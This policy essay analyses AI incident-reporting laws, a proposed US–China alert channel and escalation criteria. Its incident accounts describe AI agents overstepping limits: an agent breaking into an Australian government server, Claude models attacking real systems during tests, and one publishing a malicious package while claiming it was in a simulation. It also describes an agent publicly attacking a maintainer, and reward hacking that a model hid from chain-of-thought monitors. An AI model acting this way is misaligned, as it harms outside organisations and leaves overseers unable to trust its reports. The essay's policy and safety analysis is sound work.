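### Would any of them have helped Canberra?

The European duty probably did not apply to the Medicare break-in. Nobody was hurt, and although Services Australia closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems, that was hardly a serious and irreversible disruption. The code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach fits better, but a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that reading some program files on a statistics server was not serious. OpenAI could also argue that the model was exempt because the public could not use it. The introduction to the Act exempts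 models used purely internally, under certain conditions, but adds that the most capable models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. It is unclear how a court would read the two sentences together.

California's law is easier to apply. The break-in caused no death or injury and far less than a billion dollars of damage. The agent bypassed the portal's defences, but the published accounts do not suggest that it deceived OpenAI, so the incident fits none of the four descriptions. New York's law was not in force, but it would have led to the same result.

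If each law had covered the break-in, however, and OpenAI had learned of it on 12 August, New York would have required a report by 15 August, the code by 17 August and California by 27 August. Those deadlines fall 26, 24 and 14 days before OpenAI's email. All three periods start only when the developer finds out, or should be able to tell, so the laws would not have shortened the first 54 days.

The reports would also have gone to Brussels, Sacramento or New York. California allows officials to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the list does not include foreign governments. The EU's rules are written for its own institutions and member states. Neither law requires the developer to tell the organisation whose server its agent entered. An official who received a report might have called the Australian government, and allies do share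 such information, but Australia could not have counted on it. The channel that the United States and China agreed on in September would not have helped either, because Australia is not part of it.

OpenAI therefore told Services Australia about the breach without a clear AI-specific legal duty to do so. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. A reporting law that covers only deaths and billion-dollar damage would have missed most or all of those cases, including the ones that showed what the agents could do.

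### Australia's planned law

On 10 November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator and binding standards. The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Developers would have to give independent evaluators access, maintain security controls during development and deployment, and "rapidly" notify the government of incidents. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Williams, 2026) adds that the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that do not comply. The government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027.

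The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered in September. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is to consider "mandatory, time-bound" reporting of events that include cyber incidents involving agents and misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that an AI system's users did not intend. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that accepting the recommendation creates no duty to report yet and sets no start date.

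A law along those lines would cover the Medicare break-in and improve on the American laws, because the agent's actions would trigger it rather than the amount of damage that followed. The report would also go to the government that needed it. Controls during development could cover an internal agent like this one, which is where the longest delay began, but only if the standards require developers to examine their agents' records. If Parliament only sets a deadline of three days from discovery, a company that checks those records once a year would still comply.

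The law would have limits abroad. A developer that does no business in Australia has less reason to fear an Australian regulator, even though its agents can reach Australian websites. The plan also doesn't clearly cover cases where an agent that a company tests in Sydney breaks into a ministry in Jakarta. Indonesia would need its own law, or an Australian official willing to pass the message on.

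Governments also need people who can understand the reports. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the experts to test models and investigate incidents would come from. Marles said the review had found the country's cyber agencies to be among the best in the world. The government has not published the full review, apparently for national security reasons, so outsiders cannot check how it judged the nine days.

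### A regime in three phases

Alejandro Ortega proposes a more complete system for the United States in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). He models it on civilian nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, three sectors in which an accident could threaten the whole country. Each already has rules for reporting incidents, and he argues that advanced AI belongs in the same group.

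In the first phase, before releasing a system, a developer prepares a "national security case" explaining why the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. This phase also settles what will count as an incident. In the second phase, the developer notifies a government agency when something goes wrong. In the third, the agency helps change the developer's security and safety procedures to make a repeat less likely.

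The preparation could have helped in June. If OpenAI had written down that its research agents could not run commands on other people's servers, a log showing one doing so would have contradicted a specific claim, and staff would not have needed to debate whether health statistics were sensitive enough to matter. The third phase deals with how OpenAI runs its tests, which a notification alone leaves out because Services Australia can only repair its own server.

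As proposed, though, Ortega's regime might have missed this case. It is meant for systems after deployment, and this agent was used internally, so the rules would need to count internal use as deployment. The regime is also national and aimed at threats to national security. An American agency might reasonably have decided that a minor break-in at an Australian statistics portal posed no such threat, and the proposal would not oblige the agency to tell Australia.

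### The case for waiting

Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI had held back because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. This is a respectable reason, since early reports are often wrong, as the two companies' first accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion showed in July. A mistaken notice wastes the recipient's time, and if a developer sends many of them, people will stop reading its notices.

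Waiting achieved little. OpenAI sent a fairly detailed email after 29 days, but the government was still unsure of the facts until the briefing on 22 September. Meanwhile, Services Australia did not know about the flaw, so presumably anyone else who found it could have used it. A short message in August that gave the time and method of the break-in, and admitted that the rest was uncertain, would have let the agency close the flaw about a month sooner.

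Suppose that one early notice in five is mistaken, a rate invented for illustration. To reach 100 organisations that really had a problem, OpenAI would have sent 125 notices, and 25 recipients would have searched their servers for nothing. The other 100 would have gained up to a month to repair theirs. For ordinary websites, early notice therefore seems worthwhile. A false notice to a defence ministry could do more harm, so any notice sent to one should distinguish what the developer has checked from what it suspects.

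By October, Kwon had come to a similar view, saying the company had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information, and to use all the right channels. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) describes this as a concession that the company had botched its handling of the incident. The EU's code already works this way, with a quick first report and later corrections. The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow likewise required notice of some nuclear incidents while they were still unexplained.

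The legal objection is harder to dismiss, because a company that reports a break-in by its own agent supplies the evidence against itself, possibly before its lawyers know what happened. Several Australian experts called for OpenAI's prosecution. The government's review also suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a model does harm and its developer did not take reasonable steps to stop it. This would give developers a reason to prevent break-ins, but also a reason not to look for old ones, since they cannot report what they have avoided finding out. In the June case, the victim would probably never have known about the break-in if OpenAI had not reported it.

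Aviation has a partial answer in a scheme run by NASA, which has let American pilots report their own mistakes since the 1970s and removes their names from the reports. If a pilot broke a rule inadvertently and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally not impose a penalty. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. An AI law could similarly lower the penalty for a break-in that the developer reports promptly and raise it for one that somebody else discovers. The government could not remove the developer's name from the report, because the victim needs to know whom to contact.

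OpenAI told the Australian committee that it would welcome mandatory reporting, as did Anthropic, a rival developer whose agents have also broken into other organisations' systems. Both said so before the government had proposed a deadline, a penalty or a criminal offence.

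## The US–China channel for AI incidents

Australia can demand reports from any developer that wants to do business there. China has no such leverage over OpenAI, which does not offer its products there, and the United States has little over Chinese developers that stay out of the American market. If one country's AI agent broke into the other's ministry networks, its government would probably have to explain the incident to the other government. The two governments announced a channel for such messages on 25 and 26 September 2026. By mid-November, neither had said publicly which incidents would justify a message or who would receive it.

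### How the channel came about

Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that experts from both countries should discuss the risks of AI. The experts met once, in Geneva in May 2024. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, counts the meeting as progress and says it covered AI risks, global governance and other matters of concern to both sides. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that it stalled. They blame the mix of people who attended, and want each country to send both senior officials and technical experts.

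In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the AI talks did not resume. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, an article on the case for US–China cooperation on AI safety, Xiao (2026) pointed out that the two leading AI powers had held no official dialogue on the subject for two years while incidents became more common.

Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026 by agreeing that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At the time, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors.

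On 20 September, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) adds that Chinese state media mentioned only a discussion of issues "relating to AI". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States kept its export controls on advanced chips out of the proposal, and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Leaving out the controls probably helped, because neither government was likely to compromise on chips in exchange for a notification mechanism.

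### One agreement, two texts

The White House published its version late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the relevant passages from both.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
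| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agree on its "establishment" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | They agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | They agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers the name "super intelligence" for AI in general. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese text calls the technology AI throughout.

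The difference in terms is probably one of branding, but it could cause trouble later because neither text defines its term. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, so an American official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing break-in could argue that the agent responsible was not superintelligent. "AI incident" is too broad, since it could include a crash involving a driverless taxi.

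The other differences matter less. The White House treated the dialogue as already existing, which is fair because the presidents had agreed to one in May. Both texts describe the channel as not yet set up.

Two days later a foreign reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, whether China was changing its position. The reporter said China had long favoured broad international rules, while a warning system between two countries looked more like the American approach. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main forum and that China was also willing to stay in touch with the United States through the dialogue and other channels. He did not say how the incident channel would work.

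### What Bessent added, and what is still open

Most of the public detail comes from Bessent, who described a procedure in an early October interview for the two countries to notify each other if something went wrong. Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still presented this as a procedure Washington was going to propose, and The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026) notes that Bessent was assuming Beijing would agree. The governments had therefore agreed to have a channel before agreeing on how to use it.

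Bessent also said China was interested because it had suddenly realised that its open-source models, which anyone can download and run, posed a greater threat than it had thought. Guo had not said this in September, so it may reflect Bessent's own view of the danger as much as Beijing's.

On 10 November he told a gala in New York that the channel would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents. The dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) adds that each government would report incidents involving its own country's models.

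So the two governments have publicly settled that there will be a dialogue and a channel between them, and that the channel is for incidents. At least five things remain open:

- **The trigger.** Berkowitz found it unclear in September which incidents would be serious enough. Nearly two months later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported much the same.
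- **The operator.** No public statement names the people who will staff the channel. Bessent runs a finance ministry, which has little reason to keep AI engineers on duty at night.
- **The response time.** "Rapid" could mean minutes or days, and the governments have not said what should happen after an alert. At their average pace, the agents that entered Hugging Face would have taken some 7,800 actions in two days.
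- **The role of companies.** Neither government has said whether developers must supply the facts, or may speak on the line themselves.
- **Military systems.** Xinhua lists the planned memorandum on military crisis communication separately from the AI channel. An autonomous warship that opens fire could fall under both or neither.

The phrase "own country's models" is also ambiguous when a model's developer and operator are in different countries. In July Hugging Face, an American company, used a Chinese model running on its own computers to analyse the attack on its servers. If that model had broken into somebody's network, each government could reasonably have expected the other to report the incident, because the developer was Chinese and the operator American.

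### Designs on offer

The 2023 workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, produced a list of six confidence-building measures: crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models and their limits, labels showing that AI had produced a text or image, joint testing and exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices resembles the last of these.

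The National Security Commission on AI, which advised the American government until 2021, had earlier proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement for military machines, modelled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies. CNAS later developed the idea in detail, including rules of behaviour for uncrewed ships and aircraft. Ruhl, who manages a fund that paid for the CNAS study, notes that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, has also cited the 1972 agreement as a model. Such rules work for vehicles that meet in the open, where each side can see whether the other is obeying. Nobody can observe a software agent inside a government server in the same way, so the agreement would cover only part of the problem.

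Ruhl's 2024 proposal covers both civilian and military systems. It would update the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents and let governments communicate over a new line or the existing ones. In one of his examples, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the American military tells the Chinese military that the drone's actions are unintended. He also suggests advance notice of large training runs and new military systems, much as the 1971 agreement required notice of some missile launches. At the time, an order required American developers to tell their government about their largest training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The US government would now need another source for that information before it could share any.

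Elmgren and Koh propose a narrower channel, with civilian agencies at both ends. They think military lines are especially likely to stop working during a political dispute. The existing defence line also requires the caller to give 48 hours' notice. The State Department could run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry could run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. The diplomats have experience of talking to the other government, and the technical agencies would understand the messages. CAISI also has agreements to test the major American developers' models before release, so it already knows whom to contact at those companies.

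Use of the proposed channel would be voluntary. It would carry technical facts about malfunctions, theft, misuse by non-state actors and loss of control, and it would exclude clearly hostile acts by a state. Under the proposal, the channel also should not be used to establish attribution. That keeps accusations out of the channel, but a government that finds an unknown AI agent in its network will first want to ask, "Is this yours?" The channel would be much less useful if the rules discouraged that question.

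Godek and Elmgren propose starting with regular meetings instead of an emergency line. They model this standing dialogue on the maritime consultations that the two navies have held since 1998. Participants would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity staff.

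| Question | Ruhl | Elmgren and Koh | Godek and Elmgren |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would trigger it? | Accidents and unexplained behaviour, with advance notice of some planned activities | A discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | The two governments would agree on definitions |
| Who would run it? | A new line or the existing hotlines | Civilian agencies, perhaps the State Department and the foreign ministry with technical partners | A coordinating group with subgroups |
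| How would companies take part? | No formal role | Through the technical agencies | Through industry representatives |
| Are military systems included? | Yes | The channel would be civilian and exclude hostile acts by a state | Partly, with existing defence channels adapted for physical systems |

The last two designs would work well together, since participants in the dialogue could write the definitions that the emergency channel needs. MacCarthy and Schonander would limit any dialogue to exchanging good technical practice, without negotiation. They would exclude chip controls, Chinese access to American models and policy on open-source AI. Excluding the first two would avoid obvious disputes. But if Bessent is right that open-source models are what alarmed Beijing, excluding open-source policy would remove the subject that made Beijing willing to talk.

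### Deciding which incidents justify a message

Whoever staffs the channel will need a rule for deciding what to send. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, developed one for AI incidents in general. An assessor works through eight criteria:

1. AI helped to cause the event. If it did not, the assessor discards the case.
2. No legal exclusion applies, such as one for military systems. If one does, the assessor discards the case.
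3. A model has helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone has stolen a model's weights, or the developer has lost control. Any of these leads to immediate escalation, even if nobody has yet come to harm.
4. The event shares a root cause with other recent ones. If so, the assessor treats them as a single case.
5. The harm belongs to a recognised category and reaches level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale.
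6. Containing the event requires international coordination.
7. Permanent damage in one country has effects in others.
8. The event was a near miss that revealed a fault likely to affect other systems or countries.

The assessor chooses "escalate" if governments need to coordinate, which is the case when an incident meets the third criterion or causes harm at level 4 or above that spreads across borders. The assessor chooses "alert" if governments should share information, for example after a near miss or a cross-border incident with less serious harm, and discards everything else.

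The third criterion is modelled on the World Health Organization's requirement that members report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues also follow the WHO in leaving out intent. Officials can rarely establish intent in the first hours, and a disease spreads in the same way whether or not someone released it on purpose. Leaving out intent suits a channel between rivals, because the sender can report an event without accusing anyone or confessing to anything.

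The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". Three of the ten are particularly relevant to Washington and Beijing.

In the first case, a Chinese-linked group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. AI clearly contributed and no exclusion applied, so the case went straight to "escalate". It is unclear which part of the third criterion the case met, though the researchers may have counted the hackers' misuse as a loss of control by the developer. Even without that criterion, severe harm in several countries would have led to the same result.

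Escalating this case on a US–China line would have meant Washington warning Beijing about hackers linked to China. Elmgren and Koh would exclude such a case once someone had attributed it to a state. But Anthropic might at first have seen only an agent attacking several countries' infrastructure, and an early warning could have gone out before anyone knew that the case did not belong on this channel. The channel's rules therefore need a way to withdraw a case as well as to open one.

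In the second case, an agent proposed a change to shared software. When the volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent researched the volunteer and attacked that person in public. Nobody identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. The result was "alert", most likely because the harm was limited but other agents could do the same. If someone had shown that a developer had lost control of the agent, the third criterion would have required immediate escalation. Not knowing the operator therefore lowered the priority of the case, but a government that found such an agent in a defence network would probably worry more if it didn't know whose it was.

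The third was the Israeli military's reported use of two AI systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to identify targets. The assessors discarded it at the second criterion, so its severity did not affect the result. Gomez and colleagues defer to existing laws, many of which exclude military systems, rather than proposing the exclusion themselves. If Washington and Beijing adopted the criteria unchanged, the channel would not cover the incidents most likely to start a fight.

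Gomez and colleagues conclude that the criteria work reliably for sudden, severe events in which AI's role is clear. The criteria are less convincing for harm that builds up slowly. At its peak, the Grok chatbot's image generator produced about 6,700 sexualised images of people per hour without their consent. The researchers grouped these into one case and escalated it, even though it did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm, as their own threshold requires. This weakness matters little for an emergency line, which would leave slow problems to the regular dialogue.

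The test was small, and the researchers chose the ten incidents, applied the criteria and judged the results themselves. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. Having an American and a Chinese official apply the criteria would be a harder test. Half of the incidents were classed as "escalate". The researchers had picked serious incidents, but if ordinary ones were escalated as often, there would be too many for a line between two governments.

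Under the criteria, the Medicare break-in would have been at least an "alert", because an American company's agent had entered a foreign government's server and similar agents were visiting others. If OpenAI's failure to notice for weeks counts as a loss of control, the rating would have been "escalate". California's law would not have required a report.

"Loss of control" is the phrase that US and Chinese officials are most likely to dispute during an incident. European rules for banks avoid this kind of dispute by using measurable thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or effects in at least two member states. A US–China rule could likewise cover any AI agent that runs commands on the other government's servers without permission. Officials could check the logs for this without first agreeing on whether anyone had lost control.

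### Objections to the channel

Beijing may not answer, as it did not after the Hainan collision or the shooting down of the balloon. Ruhl argues that this poor record is a reason to put more effort into building the habit, which is a reasonable hope but little evidence that the effort will work. Elmgren and Koh offer better evidence, noting that China's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and that Xi has warned about losing control of technology. They recognise that Beijing might still demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier channels, but argue that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both are about equally afraid of an incident.

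They also hope that notices could reach Chinese technical staff without first going up the political chain. In past crises, Chinese officials avoided speaking to Americans before the leadership had taken a position, and moving the line to a civilian agency may not change that. But some messages are useful even if nobody replies. If Washington sent the internet addresses that a runaway agent was using, a Chinese engineer could block them while officials were still deciding what to say. A question about an unidentified agent needs an answer, and the two sides could find out in advance how long answers take by sending each other routine questions and timing the replies.

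Another objection is that a notice reveals information about the sender. From a report that an agent broke out of its test environment, a rival can learn roughly what the agent can do and where the developer's security is weak. If the agent used an unknown flaw, the rival may also learn how to exploit it. Elmgren and Koh would limit messages to technical facts and let each government decide what to send. A sender could, for example, give times and addresses but withhold the method until the software's makers had fixed the flaw.

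The freedom to stay silent has a cost, however. Let m be the probability that the rival would otherwise discover the incident and mistake it for an attack, H the harm from that mistake, and D the cost of disclosure. If a notice would prevent the mistake, a government that considers only its own interest sends one when

m × H > D.

Suppose, with invented figures, that H is 100 and D is 2. The government then reports an incident whenever m is above 2%. It would report an agent that caused a visible power cut, where m might be 10%, but not one that quietly read a few files, where m might be 0.5%. A voluntary channel would therefore tend to carry news of incidents that the other side was about to discover anyway, and miss those like the Medicare break-in.

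Reciprocity could strengthen the incentive to report. If staying open brings notices worth 3 from the other side, reporting the quiet intrusion gains 0.5 + 3 = 3.5, against a loss of 2. But the rival can punish silence only if it finds out about the incident, so reciprocity is weakest for incidents the rival is unlikely to discover by itself, which are also those for which the channel depends on it most.

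A government could also use the channel to lie. It could hack a ministry in the other country and blame the intrusion on a runaway AI agent or on thieves using a stolen model. It could also send a false warning to see which networks the other side rushed to inspect. Elmgren and Koh do not discuss such deception, and their exclusion of hostile acts by a state gives an attacker another reason to call its operation an accident, since the other side would then handle it as a shared technical problem.

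A notice, like a disclaimer after a military accident, is credible to the extent that an attacker would have to give something up to send it. Most spying operations would be ruined by a notice that listed the machines entered and the credentials taken before the victim had detected anything. A notice that arrives only after the victim complains, and tells the victim nothing new, proves very little. Receivers can also use a notice to repair their servers even if they don't believe the explanation. False warnings remain a nuisance, but a sender caught giving one damages trust in a line that it may need itself.

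The developer holds the facts but is not a party to the agreement. Gomez and colleagues find that for most types of incident only the developer can see the danger early, and that developers have the least incentive to report it. OpenAI took weeks to find and report the Medicare break-in, and a hotline would not have shortened that time. A caller from Beijing might reach a helpful American official at once, but that official might not have heard about the incident.

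CAISI's agreements would help with this, but they concern testing models before release, and the agents that caused trouble in 2026 were internal. No federal law places a general duty on their developers to report incidents. Godek and Elmgren's industry representatives would at least know whom to contact at any hour. A firmer arrangement would require each large developer to keep someone on call who could search its records for an address or credential and answer within a set time. The governments could test this without an incident by asking a company to find one of its own harmless test runs.

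The channel would not help with a downloadable model, because the developer has no records of what other people do with the model and cannot switch off their copies. If a Chinese open-source model caused damage in the United States, Beijing could find the company that built it within minutes and still not learn who was running it.

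## When the operator cannot explain the machine

A government that reaches the operator of a runaway AI agent will want to know what happened, whether anyone intended it, why the system did it, and what it will do next. An officer answering for a crewed aircraft can often answer all four questions at once. If the officer explains that a transport pilot misread a compass, the government learns what went wrong, that nobody meant harm, and that the aircraft will turn round when somebody corrects the pilot. With an AI agent, the four answers come from different sources, and some may not exist.

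Opacity mainly affects the third question, why the agent acted, because a developer can still read the agent's log and its own instructions. But people usually predict what a system will do from their idea of why it acted last time, so an incomplete answer to the third question also makes the answer to the fourth, what the agent will do next, less reliable.

| Question | Tornado, 2003 | MQ-9 drone, 2023 | Claude Mythos 5, 2026 |
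|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | An American missile destroyed a British aircraft | A Russian fighter hit an American drone, which Russia denied | An AI model attacked real systems during a test |
| Did anyone intend it? | No. The crew thought they were firing at a missile | The interception was deliberate; the collision may not have been | Nobody at the developer did |
| Why? | An inquiry found eight contributory factors | Only the fighter pilot could know | The developer withdrew its first explanation after six weeks |
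| What next? | Other batteries might repeat the mistake | Nothing, since the drone was in the sea | In a replica of the test, it did serious harm about 80% of the time |

### One minute to trust a computer

On 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, the Patriot crew's computer showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide what to do. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are meant to answer automatically, received no answer, and fired.

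The computer classified tracks partly by flight profile. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower, to fit the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's encrypted identification equipment had a fault, most likely in the power supply, that the cockpit may not have displayed. There was a procedure for aircraft that could not identify themselves, but the Tornado's crew had no reason to use it. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

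The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had put little emphasis on recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's path changed.

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's identification equipment and found that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, however, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more convincing, because a failed transponder should not be enough to get an aircraft shot down.

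The inquiry could explain the Patriot's behaviour because engineers had written its criteria and could read them, but the explanation came more than a year after the first shooting. In the meantime, on 2 April 2003, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. An American officer could truthfully have told the British within hours that the first shooting was a mistake, but other pilots still would not have known whether they were safe.

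### A drone with a plan

On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9, a large uncrewed aircraft, over the Black Sea. They released fuel in its path, and one struck its propeller. The drone's operators then brought it down in the sea. Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, and Sergei Shoigu, his Russian counterpart, spoke by telephone the next day, as did the two countries' most senior military officers.

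The call did not settle what had happened. Russia said that its fighters had not touched the drone, and that the drone had manoeuvred sharply and lost control while flying with its transponder off. On 16 March the Pentagon released video from the drone's camera that showed a fighter spraying fuel and, after a break in the picture, a damaged propeller. The video was good evidence of a collision, but it could not show what the fighter pilot had meant to do, so the drone's part in the incident was easier to explain than the pilot's. General Mark Milley said the aggressive interception was intentional but that he did not know whether the contact was.

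The drone's pilot could not have answered the fighters in the usual way. A remote pilot may be thousands of kilometres away, watching a narrow camera view delayed by a second or more, and could easily miss a fighter rocking its wings. Interceptors are more likely to reach the pilot of a civil drone by radio or through its air traffic controllers. For a military drone, they may have to go through the other side's headquarters.

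If the control link fails, the pilot cannot pass on an instruction either. Operators therefore program a response before take-off. The details differ between aircraft, but a typical sequence is:

1. The drone continues for a set time in case the link returns.
2. Its transponder sends a code for a lost link, which in the United States is 7400.
3. It flies a stored route to a holding point and circles there while the operators try to reconnect.
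4. If they fail, it returns to base and lands, or comes down at a place they chose beforehand.

Nobody is controlling the drone, but anyone with a copy of the plan can tell where it should be in ten minutes, even if nobody knows why the link failed. Air traffic controllers can use the plan to keep other aircraft out of the way.

Such plans sometimes fail. In August 2010 a US Navy helicopter drone lost its link over Maryland, and a software fault kept it from turning back. It entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control. In September 2009 an American MQ-9 stopped responding over Afghanistan and headed for the northern border with Tajikistan, so the air force sent a fighter to shoot it down. Tajikistan did not need to know why the drone had stopped responding.

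AI agents have no standard lost-link plan. A developer could create one by giving each agent access permits that expire after fifteen minutes unless a separate program renews them. If supervision broke down, the agent would lose its access. This would work only for permits the developer issues, so agents using stolen credentials, as OpenAI's did in July, could keep operating.

### An explanation that lasted six weeks

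After OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It notified them on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

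Once somebody looked, it took a day to learn what had happened, but the earliest of these incidents dated from April. The search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no others as serious.

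Anthropic could also say that no employee had intended the break-ins. The exercises required the models to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Their instructions are good evidence of what the staff wanted, but a suspicious government would still notice that those instructions included hacking something.

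In July Anthropic said the models had behaved as they did because they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. It based this explanation largely on their chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. In September it withdrew the explanation as too confident and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements about what they believed.

The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of programs. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers tested that statement in several ways:

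- They showed each result the model had received to fresh copies of the same model, one result at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so after about 1% of its actions.
- They restarted the model just before it committed itself to the PyPI plan and added signs that the system in front of it was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of them, the same as before.
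- They added a line stating outright that the server was live on the public internet. It then never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.
- They reminded it which systems were within the scope of the task. It stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three steps earlier.

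The second experiment is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If the model attacked because it thought nothing was real, making it doubt this should have reduced the attacks, but it did not. The third experiment partly supports the explanation, because the model stopped when it was certain that the situation was real. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. That is a fair description of the pattern, but it does not identify a cause, and Anthropic found no single root cause in the model's training.

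Asking the model did not help much. When it admitted that its actions might do real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it went back to insisting that everything was simulated. It was also twice as likely to admit possible harm in what the researchers described as a private note. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper from December 2025, had found that follow-up questions make a model's reasoning more informative to a monitor. Both findings can be true, because more answers give an investigator more to compare even if no single answer is trustworthy.

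Suppose Anthropic had given its July explanation to a foreign government whose ministry Claude had entered. The explanation would have been sincere, but Anthropic would have had to retract it six weeks later. Correcting a public report is to a company's credit, but in a crisis, a government that had held back because of the original explanation might take the correction as proof that it was a lie.

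### Reasoning that reveals less

Anthropic's mistake was to rely on written reasoning, which other developers and governments also use to supervise agents. Such reasoning is often informative, but training can make it less so. Developers train models by rewarding good results, and a model sometimes earns the reward through a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it may write a program that passes the tests without doing the job.

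Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

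If those features are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and those the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought its behaviour was improving. In a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the penalised run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

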